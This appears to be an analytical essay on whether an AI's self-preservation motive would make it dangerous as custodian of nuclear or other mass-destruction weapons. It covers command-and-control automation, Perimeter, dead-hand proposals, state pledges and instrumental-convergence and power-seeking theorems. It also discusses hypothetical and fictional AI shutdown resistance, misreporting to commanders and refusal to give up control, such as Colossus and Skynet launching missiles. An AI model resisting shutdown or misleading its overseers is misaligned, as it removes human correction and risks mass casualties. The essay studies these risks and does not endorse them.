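# Would an AI's wish to preserve itself make it a dangerous custodian of weapons of mass destruction?

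## What would it mean for an AI to have custody of such weapons?

Weapons of mass destruction are nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. A custodian is a person or system with effective power to release such a weapon, withhold it, or keep others from it. People have always filled that role, but machines do a growing share of the work around it. In *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, Mishra and Reiner (2025) write that automation and artificial intelligence have been part of nuclear operations for decades, and they expect more of both. If an AI system became the custodian and was disposed to keep itself running, would that disposition make it more likely to use the weapons, or to threaten to?

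Some people think an AI's wish to preserve itself would make it a dangerous custodian, because an AI that controlled missiles could stop anyone from switching it off. Others doubt that an AI would have such a wish, or think that wanting to survive would make it more careful about nuclear war. The question is hard to settle while "custody", "dangerous" and "self-preservation" each have several meanings.

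Almost everything written about machine custody concerns nuclear weapons, particularly nuclear command and control, meaning the people, procedures and machines used to warn of attack, decide on nuclear use and transmit the order. The same terms apply to chemical and biological weapons. A program that controlled the locks of a nerve-agent depot would be a custodian, and so would one that ran a laboratory able to grow a pathogen, though the release of a pathogen, unlike a missile launch, might go unnoticed for days.

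### Five levels of custody

A system's power over a weapon depends on what it can do, whatever its official role. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, John Shanahan (2025), a retired US lieutenant general, gives the official American list of nuclear command functions: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, making the decision, and directing the forces once someone has decided. An AI could be used for any of these functions.

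At the lowest level, the AI **advises**. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, described the attraction as speed. After a president says what he wants to do, staff can come back with options in a couple of minutes instead of a couple of hours (Trevithick, 2025, *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal*). People still choose, but software has helped write the options.

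At the next level up, the AI **filters warnings**. Mishra and Reiner explain that missile-warning software already picks out launches and trajectories from sensor data and passes them to human operators for validation. NORAD, which monitors North American airspace, has a system called Pathfinder that merges data from more than 300 sensors into one picture. No operator could follow that many feeds, so operators see the software's interpretation of them.

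The AI then **transmits orders**. Trevithick reports that Major General Ty Neuman of the US Air Force told a military symposium in 2025 that signals would be going in a hundred directions, some of them compromised, and no human operator could tell which path was safe. Neuman wants an AI to pick the route that orders take from the president to the crews who would fire.

At the next level up, the AI **launches under conditions that people set in advance**. A human precedent is pre-delegation, in which a president tells commanders beforehand when they may fire without asking. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, trace the American version to an authorisation that President Eisenhower gave in 1957. Up to seven senior commanders held such authority between his presidency and Gerald Ford's. For the machine version, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025),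 in *Out of the Loop*, describe a computer that, once switched on, could fire nuclear weapons without further human involvement. The Soviet system Perimeter came close. If it detected signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil and had lost its link to the leadership, it passed launch authority to an officer in a bunker, so a person still had to act.

At the highest level of custody, the AI **decides for itself whether to launch**. It weighs the situation as a president would, with no written conditions to follow.

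Strictly speaking, only the upper three levels are custody. A system that transmits orders can withhold a weapon by failing to deliver the order, and the two kinds of launcher can release one. An adviser or a warning filter can do neither. But custody is defined by *effective* power, which a system's formal level can understate. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, warn of automation bias, the tendency of users to surrender their own judgement to a machine, especially in a crisis. If a president has six minutes to respond to a screen full of incoming missiles, the software behind the screen has made much of the decision. Four of the five major nuclear powers have said that people will keep control of the decision, but participants in the meeting behind the Federation of American Scientists' *AI x Nuclear Command, Control, and Communication* (2025) pointed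 out that there is no agreement on what this means in practice.

The top two levels are also not fully separate. Pre-delegation exists for cases where all contact with the president is lost, so the commander must already hold everything a legitimate launch order needs. Feaver and Geers observe that such a commander can therefore make an unauthorised use look authorised to everyone further down the chain. Similarly, a machine that can launch when its conditions hold can physically launch when they don't, unless a separate lock prevents it. This matters less for a program of if-then rules, which does only what its rules specify, barring bugs and tampering. It matters a good deal for a language-model agent (a large language model that can act through tools over many steps), because it has to interpret its instructions before it follows them.

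### The always/never standard and four ways to fail it

A custodian of nuclear weapons is usually expected to meet the always/never standard, a name that an article in War on the Rocks credits to Peter Feaver. As Giles David Arceneaux of the University of Colorado puts it, the weapons should always launch when ordered, but never without proper authorisation. "Always" includes the worst case, a surprise attack that has killed half the government. This matters for deterrence, which means preventing an act by credibly threatening harm that outweighs its gain. An enemy who thinks a first strike would prevent retaliation has less to fear from striking.

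The "always" and "never" requirements conflict. A coded lock on a warhead helps with "never" but hurts "always", because the code may not arrive. Delegating launch authority in advance has the opposite effect. Feaver and Geers add another requirement, that civilians control nuclear weapons more tightly than conventional ones, and note that measures to meet it tended to make the original conflict worse.

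A custodian can fail this standard in two ways. The first is *use without authority*, which breaks the "never" half. General Curtis LeMay, who ran the American bomber force, came close to announcing that he would do this in 1957, when he told a presidential commission that if he saw Soviet planes massing for an attack he would destroy them on the ground. That is pre-emption, striking first because one expects to be struck, and LeMay seems to have believed that the decision was his. The second is *failure to act on a valid order*, which breaks the "always" half. The order need not be to fire. Shanahan's account of force direction includes terminating a strike and disabling a weapon, so a custodian that ignored an order to stand down would also fail.

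The standard also takes some things for granted, and a custodian can fail there too.

Always/never assumes that whoever gives the order knows what is happening. *The Algorithm and the Bomb* (Nazir and Imtiaz) recounts how, shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, the Soviet warning system reported to Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, at its highest level of confidence, that five American missiles were on their way. Petrov correctly judged the alarm false. Had his superiors believed the warning and ordered a strike, the order would have been valid and the weapons would have worked, so always/never would have been satisfied. *Misreporting* therefore has to count as a separate failure. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation gives a false alarm from an AI warning system as its worst case, and Davis (2019), in *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?*, argues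 that modernised command systems should put more weight on preventing ill-informed or unwise use. A custodian can also misreport by staying silent about a real attack, or by giving a false account of whether it is working or keeping to its conditions.

The standard also assumes that the authorities can take custody back. When human commanders hold pre-delegated power, it should return to the president once communications are restored, but Feaver and Geers expect that to be difficult in a fast-moving crisis. With a machine, taking custody back may mean switching it off, retraining it or replacing it. If the custodian prevents this, the failure is *refusal to give up control*, even if it has never fired a weapon and obeys every other order. The opposite is corrigibility, a system's readiness to let its overseers correct, replace or stop it.

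A custodian is dangerous if it makes at least one of these four failures more likely. How many of them it could cause depends on its level of custody.

| What the system does | Who decides on a launch | Failures it can bring about by itself |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advises | People, from its options | Misreporting |
| Filters warnings | People, from its picture of events | Misreporting |
| Transmits orders | People | Misreporting; failure to act on a valid order; refusal to give up control of the channel; use without authority, if it can compose an order as well as carry one |
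| Launches under preset conditions | People, in advance | All four |
| Launches on its own judgement | The system | All four |

In the bottom row, the government has told the machine to launch whenever it thinks best, so hardly any launch would be unauthorised, however terrible. The rule "never without authority" then protects little more than the government's power to withdraw that permission. Keeping to the rule therefore depends almost entirely on whether the machine will give up control when told to.

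Reducing the risk of one failure can also raise the risk of another. A custodian that could never fire would never use the weapons without authority, but it would be useless as a deterrent. To call one custodian safer than another, we therefore have to specify which failure we are concerned about. Someone who mostly fears accidental war will rank custodians differently from someone who mostly fears a surprise attack.

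### What a system might preserve, and why

A self-preservation motive is anything that makes a system tend to act so that it, its copies or its goals continue. It need not involve fear or any other feeling. A program that moved itself to another computer whenever its own began to fail would have such a motive in this minimal sense, though a thermostat does not.

An AI's motive to preserve itself could have three sources. It is *instrumental* if the system tends to stay in operation because that serves some other goal. For example, a warning system has to be on to give warnings. The thesis that agents with very different goals would all have reason to seek survival, among other means, is called instrumental convergence. The motive is *final* if the system wants survival for its own sake, as animals seem to. It may also be *imitated*. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing,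 in which people try to stay alive and fictional computers beg not to be switched off, and a model may reproduce this behaviour in a similar situation.

The source of the motive matters because it affects when the AI would stop acting on it. An instrumental motive should disappear when shutdown serves the AI's goal better than continuing to run. A final motive would persist, though something the AI wanted more could outweigh it. An imitated motive might come and go with the wording of a message, which would make the AI a less predictable custodian of missiles.

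People rarely need to ask what they want to preserve, because they have one body and one mind. An AI system has three things it could preserve: a *running copy*, which is a process on a particular computer; *weights*, the numbers produced by training, which anyone with the right hardware can use to start another copy; and *goals*, the outcomes it tends to bring about. One of these can be preserved while another is lost. For example, an AI looks after a group of missiles from a computer in a bunker, and its goal is to keep them ready for use. The air force considers three changes.

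- It could switch off the bunker computer and start the same model at another site. The running copy ends, while the weights and the goals carry on.
- It could retrain the model in place, without stopping the process, so that it works towards dismantling the missiles. The copy keeps running, but the old weights and the old goals are gone.
- It could delete the model and install a new one from another company, trained for the same job. The copy and the weights are gone, and the goals survive in the replacement.

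A system that protected its running copy would resist being moved or replaced but tolerate being retrained. One that protected its weights would accept being moved but resist being retrained or replaced. One that cared only about its goals would object only to being retrained, and might even help install a successor it trusted. So knowing that a custodian wants to survive isn't enough to predict which of these changes it would resist.

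### Colossus and Skynet

The worry reached the public through fiction. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) names *The Invisible Boy* (1957) as arguably the first film to bring AI and nuclear weapons together. The fullest early version is D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), filmed as *Colossus: The Forbin Project* in 1970. The United States gives a computer full control of its missiles, believing that an unemotional machine will keep the country safer. Colossus discovers a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and the two begin to exchange messages that nobody can follow. When the alarmed leaders cut the link, both machines fire missiles and hold back their defences until it is restored. Later, in the film, technicians secretly try to disarm the warheads, and Colossus detonates two of them as a warning against interference. In the 1991 sequel to *The Terminator*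 (1984), the computer Skynet becomes self-aware, and its operators panic and try to shut it down. It responds by launching missiles at Russia, knowing that Russia will fire back at the United States.

Both stories begin at the top level of custody, and in *Colossus* the designers deliberately made the handover irreversible by putting the computer inside a mountain with its own reactor. A human tyrant with the same control would be nearly as alarming, so a good part of the horror comes from the arrangement, whatever the machine wants.

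Skynet's wish to survive is also unexplained. It appears as soon as Skynet becomes self-aware, as though the two were the same thing. Colossus first fires when people cut its communications link, before anyone has tried to switch it off. It fires to protect the link, and later to protect a plan for ending war that it has developed from its original orders. On the distinctions above, Colossus is guarding its goals, and its own survival matters as a means to them.

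Finally, both stories assume that launching the weapons works. The leaders in *Colossus* give in while the missiles are still in the air. Skynet starts a war and still has enough power and industry afterward to go on building machines, even though most of the people who ran the power stations are dead.

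## How close are states to giving an AI control over nuclear weapons?

As far as the public record shows, no state has given an AI the power to launch a nuclear weapon. At the end of 2026, the known uses of AI are at the two lowest levels of custody, giving advice and filtering warnings. The US military would like to use it for the third level, transmitting orders. The Soviet system Perimeter came close to the fourth level in the 1980s without using anything people would now call AI.

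Public evidence is limited. Lin writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that outsiders do not know how any specific country uses AI for any specific task in nuclear command and control. Most of the evidence is from the United States, because American generals give speeches about their plans. The lack of similar reports from Russia or North Korea is only weak evidence that nothing is happening there.

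### Warning, planning and communications

Machines do the most in early warning, where human operators still judge what the software flags. Agahi (2026) explains in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that newer programs would take over some of that judgment. In 2024, Northrop Grumman was developing a machine-learning program for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile, so that operators see fewer false tracks. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has since announced plans for a tool that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence to find connections analysts might miss.

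Both are warning filters. A program that removes a false track makes an accidental war less likely, but it could also remove a real one without the operator knowing. Agahi describes another use that seems safer, detecting odd sensor readings that indicate broken equipment. Technical failures caused several past false alarms, and such a program gives operators a reason to doubt what they see.

Much less is public about planning. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball quotes the head of US Strategic Command as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning are "now integral" to the command's mission and help it interpret vast data streams. That could mean software that drafts strike options or software that sorts maintenance records. Lin thinks AI could help with both kinds of work. Staff have time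 to check a prediction that a missile part will soon fail, or a cruise missile's flight path that a program worked out in peacetime, but they may have no time to check a list of strike options during an attack.

In communications, an AI that would choose a safe route for a president's orders is still only something officers say they want. Trevithick reports that the officials who want more AI also promise to keep people "in or at least on the loop". A person *in* the loop has to act before anything happens, while a person *on* the loop watches the machine and can interrupt it. Being on the loop may be enough for routing messages, but for a launch it would mean that the machine fires unless somebody stops it in time. General Cotton asked for the stricter version, "a human decision in the loop", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in 'Tech-Saturated'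 World* (2025).

Lin also suggests using AI to help decide who gets near the weapons, which doesn't fit neatly into the levels. It could flag personnel whose behaviour has become worrying, or recognise authorised people by the way they walk. This may well strengthen human control, as Lin intends, but a program that controlled the doors would itself have a small amount of custody. If it malfunctioned, it could lock out the crew or the technicians sent to replace it.

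The best public evidence about China comes from its military's procurement requests. AI Frontiers cites a study of more than 9,000 published AI-related requests for proposals, none of which involved using AI for nuclear decisions. This is decent evidence about China's ordinary priorities, but a secret nuclear project probably wouldn't appear in a published request.

### How Perimeter is reported to work

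The Soviet Union built Perimeter because its leaders feared that an American first strike would kill them before they could order a reply. It is the best-known example of automated retaliation, or a dead hand, an arrangement in which a machine launches, or releases authority to launch, after an attack. Moscow has never published the design. Outsiders rely mainly on interviews with retired Soviet officers, many of them in David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), so some details may be wrong or out of date. The reported sequence is:

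1. In a crisis, the leadership switches the system on. In normal times it lies dormant.
2. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on the country's territory, such as flashes, radiation and ground shock.
3. The system checks whether its links to the military leadership still work. If they do, the leaders keep the decision.
4. If there have been explosions and the links are dead, authority to launch passes to a small crew in a deep bunker.
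5. The crew decides whether to fire special command rockets, which carry radio transmitters where the warheads would normally be.
6. The rockets fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles, which then fire without any action by their own crews.

The leaders therefore decide whether to switch the system on, and the bunker crew decides whether to fire. An officer who had just felt his own country being destroyed might choose not to fire because he saw no point in destroying another. Hoffman reports that the Soviets also considered a fully automatic version with no crew, but that the leadership rejected it. Once the command rockets take off, the rest is automatic.

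Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who worked on Perimeter, told *Wired* in 2009 that the system was partly meant to calm the leadership down. A leader who received an ambiguous warning could switch it on and wait, instead of having to choose between firing at once and risking the loss of any chance to reply. If Yarynich was right, automating part of the retaliation made a launch on a false alarm less likely, because the system required actual explosions, not just a radar picture.

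The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty. It is not publicly known whether Russia has since added AI to it or removed the crew.

### The proposal for an American dead hand

In 2019 two American deterrence specialists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued in War on the Rocks that *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*. Hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles shorten the time between the first warning and the first explosion, and they feared that the existing American system would be too slow to detect an attack, choose a response and get the order to its forces. They suggested that the country might need an AI-based system, with response decisions made in advance, that could do all three.

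This machine would have been at the fourth level of custody. Perimeter waits for nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership, but this machine would have had to act on warning, while the attacking missiles were still in the air and the president might still be alive. It would therefore have been far more exposed to false alarms.

Lin's example of such an alarm is from November 1979, when someone loaded a training tape into an operational American warning computer and the screens showed a Soviet attack. Lin argues that an AI that combined all the sensor data would almost certainly have taken the attack for a real one, because a realistic training tape contains the same data a real attack would produce. "Almost certainly" may be too strong. The officers on duty checked directly with the radar and satellite stations, which had detected nothing, and an AI connected to those stations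 could have found the same contradiction if it had been designed to check for one.

Others objected to the idea itself. When asked about the article in September 2019, Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said the United States did not need a dead hand. He said he strongly supported military AI in general, but not in nuclear command and control.

States may also be able to solve this problem without a machine. Lin points out that missile submarines at sea can generally survive a first strike and retaliate afterwards. The pressure to fire within minutes comes mostly from missiles in silos, which an attack could destroy on the ground. A country that retired those missiles, or was prepared to lose them, would have much less reason to automate its response. Lowther and McGiffin could fairly reply that surviving submarines are useless if nobody is left to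 give them an order, but that supports something closer to Perimeter, or to the pre-delegation that Eisenhower chose, than a system that launches on warning. Schwartz and Horowitz have studied the separate question of whether an automated threat deters better than a human one.

The US government did not adopt the proposal. Lin writes that there has been no serious proposal to let a computer decide whether to launch. Lowther and McGiffin's article is at least a partial exception, although they could say that people would make the decision in advance, when writing the responses.

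### What governments have promised

Since 2022, several governments have committed to human control. Lin quotes the early American, British, French and Chinese promises. The main UN text is the General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) (Resolution 80/23). The newest addition is an understanding between Presidents Trump and Xi from November 2026. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports it from a television interview with Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary.

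| Commitment | What people must control | Standing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | All actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or end nuclear use | Policy of the Biden administration |
| UK defence AI strategy, 2022 | The weapons, through "human political control" at all times | Government policy |
| Paper by France, the UK and the US, 2022 | All actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use | Joint policy statement |
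| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Political statement |
| Section 1638 of the US defence act for fiscal 2025 | The actions that carry out a president's decision on nuclear use | Statement of policy in a statute |
| UN Resolution 80/23, December 2025 | The whole system of nuclear command, control and communications, with any AI in it | Not binding |
| Trump–Xi understanding, November 2026 | "Major military actions" of any kind | One US official's account |

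The Biden–Xi statement is the best known of these and one of the narrowest. The two leaders affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and the Chinese version adds "instead of AI". Neither version defines "control" or "decision". A president who approved whatever a machine recommended would satisfy the wording. A "dead hand" system, which launches automatically, arguably would too, because people decided beforehand when it should fire.

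Section 1638 is more specific about the launch itself. It states that US policy is for the use of AI not to compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires positive human actions. That seems to rule out a launch without human involvement. But the section is a declaration of policy with no penalty, and it has little bearing on how the president reaches the decision. A 2023 bill, which Congress did not pass, would have gone further and barred federal spending on any autonomous launch system without meaningful human control.

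The 2022 posture review is broader, because "informing" a decision should include warning and advice. But Lin finds it unclear whether "the loop" covers assessing early-warning data or recommending targets.

In Resolution 80/23, the UN General Assembly demands human control and oversight of the entire command system. It also urges nuclear states to publish policies under which such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. According to the United Nations, the vote was 118 to 9 with 44 abstentions, and the opponents included the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) notes that no nuclear-weapon state supported it. Three of the governments that voted against it had already made similar promises, which suggests that governments are more willing to promise human control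 than to let other countries define it. The American delegation had objected to a companion resolution on military AI as a step towards global governance of the technology, and *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) presents the vote on the nuclear text as part of the same outlook.

The events of 2026 fit that pattern. In September the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI and open a channel for AI incidents. The official texts in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) don't specify what counts as an incident. In October India told a UN committee that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", as quoted in News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). In December the 75 countries that have committed to abolishing nuclear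 weapons called on the nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control, according to WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

The Trump–Xi understanding, reached in Shenzhen, covers more than nuclear weapons and is the vaguest of the set. Bessent said humans should be "involved" in any military decision an AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major" actions. Being involved is weaker than being in control, and it isn't clear who decides which actions are major. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

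Lin concludes that no one could verify an agreement to limit AI in nuclear command, even with very intrusive inspections. Analysts can count silos and submarines in satellite images, but they can't check software that way. An inspector standing next to a computer would have to examine the code it is actually running to know what it does, and a government that wanted to cheat could disguise the code's purpose.

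This is convincing for software but somewhat less so for hardware. A government could show visitors that a launch requires two people to turn keys in separate locks. The demonstration would be worth something even though the government could rewire the locks after the visitors left. No similar demonstration could show how much a president relies on a machine's advice. The final physical act is therefore the easiest part of human control to check, but hardly anyone proposes to automate it.

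### Will leaders hand over the decision?

The political scientist P. W. Singer argued in AI Frontiers in June 2026 that governments will not give launch authority to an AI, now or later. Some of his reasons are technical. An AI would have to resist enemies' attempts to fool it, which has proved very difficult, and there is no data from past nuclear wars to train it on. He also cites Section 1638 and the Biden–Xi statement. But he accepts that technology improves and that governments can change or ignore laws, so his case depends mainly on politics.

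Singer thinks no leader would let an AI make the most important decision of the leader's life. Presidents wouldn't let a machine choose a Supreme Court justice, so they would hardly let one decide to start a nuclear war. A democratic leader who proposed it would face public outrage, and authoritarian leaders are even less inclined to share power. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission has the authority to launch. Singer adds that armed forces have little need for AI in nuclear weapons. They want it for finding and hitting thousands of moving targets in a conventional war, while nuclear weapons are mostly for large targets that planners chose long ago.

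Singer is probably right about formal authority in peacetime, but his claim about all future leaders is harder to accept. Eisenhower pre-delegated part of the decision, and Soviet leaders built Perimeter, because they feared they would be dead when the decision had to be made. A leader can be extremely jealous of power and still want to make sure that someone, or something, retaliates. These cases don't support Singer on delegation, but they give him some support on machines, because both arrangements left the final step to a human and the Soviets reportedly rejected a fully automatic system.

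The opposing worry is that control could move to a machine without anyone deciding to hand it over. In the scenario Lin describes, an automated chain turns satellite and radar data into a confident recommendation to the national leader, with no people in between. The leader still decides, so the state has kept its promise of human control. But the leader knows only what the machine has reported and has no independent way to check it.

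Singer doesn't think leaders would blindly follow a machine's advice against their own judgement. In the case Lin describes, however, the leader may have no judgement independent of the advice. Petrov doubted his computer's warning in 1983, and the American officers in 1979 could call the radar stations to check theirs. Officers may lose that kind of check if one program combines the data from every sensor and commanders stop maintaining other sources of information.

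Shorter decision times make this worse, and much of the evidence comes from Singer, although it counts against his own conclusion. He estimates that leaders have traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to verify an attack and respond, and that manoeuvring hypersonic weapons, which warning systems detect later, cut this to less than ten. He also notes that leaders under pressure tend to fix on the first ideas they hear. In the Cuban Missile Crisis, some of the most dangerous options came up in the first days, and President Kennedy's advisers had time to discard them. If software produces the options within two minutes, as General Cotton hoped, the first ideas a president hears will be the software's. Kimball makes the related point that machine speed may weaken human oversight of the plans behind a decision as well as of the decision itself.

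Nobody has shown that such a transfer has happened in a nuclear force, and Agahi's example is from conventional war. In February 2026, during the American and Israeli war against Iran, a strike on an elementary school in Minab killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The US military was using AI in that war to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets. Agahi presents the strike as a case of relying on assessments without properly checking the intelligence behind them. It shows that hurried checking can lead to civilian deaths, but a campaign against thousands of targets is very different from a single decision that a president makes with advisers in the room.

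A reasonable test of who has control is whether the people in charge would notice if the machine were wrong. Governments could test this in exercises by feeding their systems false signs of an attack and recording how many officers objected. Published results would be better evidence of human control than any statement so far.

An AI that wanted to survive could therefore currently use a nuclear weapon only through people. To use one to prevent its own shutdown, a warning filter or an adviser would have to mislead the officers who can fire it. A program that sorts radar tracks by speed and altitude is very unlikely to do that, but a language-model agent that wrote briefings for commanders more plausibly could. The public doesn't know which kind of AI Strategic Command means when it calls the technology integral, and this difference makes that one of the more important unknowns.

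### Biological and chemical weapons

There is no public sign that any state has put an AI in charge of biological or chemical weapons. International treaties ban both, and in 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the chemical stockpiles that treaty members had declared. No government openly keeps biological or chemical weapons, so none has published rules about who or what may release them. Secret programmes may exist. The US government has accused Russia and North Korea of running biological ones, but it is unknown how they control any such weapons.

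Most concern about AI in this area is that it could help someone make a weapon, which is a different problem from custody. But a civilian laboratory could give an AI custody by accident. Researchers already use software to run experiments with little supervision. A program that operated the equipment and locks in a building with a dangerous pathogen would have a custodian's power, even if the laboratory had bought it only to save on staff.

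## Does having a goal give an AI a reason to stay in operation?

The best-known argument that an AI would try to keep running is that an AI with almost any goal has a reason to do so, even if nobody gave it a wish to survive, because it can't pursue the goal after somebody switches it off. This is mostly correct as a claim about reasons. But the reason can be very weak, and it disappears if a replacement would pursue the same goal just as well, which is often true when the job is guarding weapons.

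### From a goal to a reason to survive

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro used economists' model of a rational agent to predict how a machine would act if it pursued a goal efficiently. Whatever the goal, he expected the machine to protect itself, keep others from changing its goal, improve itself and gather resources. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning only that they will be present unless someone specifically counteracts them.

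The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and the book *Superintelligence* (2014). He held that intelligence and goals are independent, so a very intelligent machine could have almost any goal, even making as many paperclips as possible. People may therefore be unable to predict its goal, but if instrumental convergence is true, they can still predict some of the means it will use. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the same point with the example of a robot that has to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it's switched off.

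The argument has four premises:

1. The system has a goal and chooses whatever action it expects to serve that goal best.
2. It expects the goal to be better served if it keeps running than if someone switches it off.
3. It knows that someone might switch it off, and it has some way to prevent this.
4. Preventing it costs the system less, measured by what the system cares about, than it would lose from the shutdown.

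If all four premises are true, the system will try to prevent its shutdown. None of them involves fear, so the objection that only evolution produces creatures that want to live isn't enough to refute the argument. Premise 3 excludes thermostats and most ordinary software. Much of the serious criticism targets premise 4, which short versions of the argument tend to leave out.

In *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, Chin (2026) claims only that a capable system with a goal *may* have a reason to stay in operation. Chin then turns to experiments on shutdown resistance to find out whether real systems act on that reason.

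A small example shows how strong the reason is. Suppose an AI will finish its task with probability 0.9 if nobody interferes, but its operators will switch it off first with probability 0.3. Its chance of finishing is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. If it could rule out a shutdown, its chance would rise to 0.9, a gain of 0.27. If finishing is worth 1 to the system and failing is worth 0, it will resist only if the drawbacks of resisting add up to less than 0.27 on that scale.

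Resisting shutdown could take time away from the task or damage something else the system values. If resisting meant lying to the operators, and the system valued not lying at more than 0.27, it would let them switch it off. Resistance can also fail. If a failed attempt made shutdown certain, an attempt with a 50% chance of success would give the system a 0.45 chance of finishing, compared with 0.63 if it did nothing. The attempt would need more than a 70% chance of success to be worth making.

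The example assumes that an action advances a goal if it makes success more probable. The philosopher Nate Sharadin questions this assumption in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. He argues that Bostrom's reasoning needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, and that the existing accounts, including the probabilistic one, don't support the frightening conclusions. The probabilistic account seems good enough for a task that the system either finishes or doesn't. It works less well for a vague goal such as "keep the country safe", where it isn't clear what would count as success.

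### The power-seeking theorem

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) expressed part of the argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They describe an environment as a set of states, like the squares on a board, with actions that take an agent from one state to another. A *reward function* assigns each state a number for how good it is for the agent to be there. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and an *optimal* policy is one that no other policy beats. Shutdown is a state that the agent can enter but never leave. Turner and colleagues then ask how many reward functions make it optimal to end up in shutdown.

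Suppose a machine can either shut down or enter a corridor that leads to three rooms, any of which it can stay in for good. Each place has a reward drawn at random, independently and from the same range. If the machine maximizes its average reward over the long run, the corridor's reward doesn't matter, because the machine spends only one step there. Shutdown and the three rooms are equally likely to have the highest reward, so the machine should stay on in three cases out of four.

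The range of rewards doesn't matter. Any four different rewards, such as 10, 5, 3 and 1, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways, and shutdown gets the highest reward in six of them. Turner and colleagues define "most" reward functions by counting rearrangements like this. They prove that, for any starting rewards, at least as many rearrangements favour avoiding shutdown as favour shutdown. The imbalance usually grows with the number of alternatives. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who walks into a ghost reaches one final screen, while a player who avoids it can still reach thousands of different long-run outcomes. Most ways of scoring the game therefore make it optimal to avoid the ghost, even if they are nothing like the real score.

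The paper's title uses "power" in a technical sense. A state's power is the best long-run result an agent could get from it, averaged over the possible reward functions. If rewards are drawn evenly at random between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw, and the corridor has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws. An agent that stays on gains power in this sense, though it may have no power over any person.

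The theorem's result about shutdown assumes that the agent cares about the long run. If the machine at the fork cared only about its next step, it would compare only shutdown and the corridor, and prefer each half the time. The theorem also assumes that the agent behaves optimally in a fully observable environment with a finite number of states. Turner and colleagues concede that even superhuman trained systems rarely behave optimally.

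Turner and Tadepalli (2022) address that last problem in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They call a decision-making method *retargetable* if changing a setting, such as the reward in training, would redirect it from one outcome to another. If a machine is as easy to aim at each of the three rooms as at shutdown, most settings will send it to a room, even if it chooses badly. A machine that always picked the *worst* of the four end states would also avoid shutdown three times out of four, so the result doesn't depend on optimal behaviour.

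The remaining assumption, that every rearrangement counts equally, is harder to remove. It treats a goal as equally likely to be any of them, but developers choose goals for a reason. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but reply that one without bad incentives may be hard to find. Turner has since criticised the first paper for treating reward as what a trained system tries to maximise, when reward is a signal that shapes the system during training. A system trained with a reward for guarding missiles may not end up pursuing that reward, or even the goal of guarding missiles.

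### Is survival worth what it costs?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow questions whether an AI will pursue survival just because survival would help it achieve its goal. He points out that a billion dollars would help him do many things, but he isn't trying to become a billionaire, because it would take more time than the money is worth to him and he would probably fail. Similarly, survival could be useful to an AI without being worth what the AI would have to do to secure it.

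Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, with randomly chosen desires, to see how much follows from rationality alone. Sia can care about anything, including how an outcome came about, so delivering coffee after resisting a shutdown and delivering it without resisting are different outcomes for her. Gallow proves that in any one-off choice between two options, such as allowing a shutdown or preventing it, Sia is as likely to prefer one as the other.

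When there are more than two options, the AI's choices lean towards those that leave less to chance. The expected value of an option with many possible results is an average over them, so it tends to fall in the middle. An option with one certain result is exactly as good or bad as that result, so it is more often the best or the worst option. Gallow doubts that this favours survival, because keeping a new and disruptive agent alive may leave more to chance than destroying it. Resisting a shutdown probably also leaves more to chance, since the operators' reaction would be hard to predict.

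But some of Gallow's results support the argument he criticises. Suppose someone offers Sia a different prize each day, and she can either take it, which ends the game, or wait. If there are four prizes and she cares only about which one she gets, she should take the first only if she prefers it to the other three. That happens a quarter of the time, as at the fork. Gallow and Turner and colleagues therefore agree that an agent with unknown goals will tend to keep its options open, but they disagree about whether this amounts to a tendency to survive.

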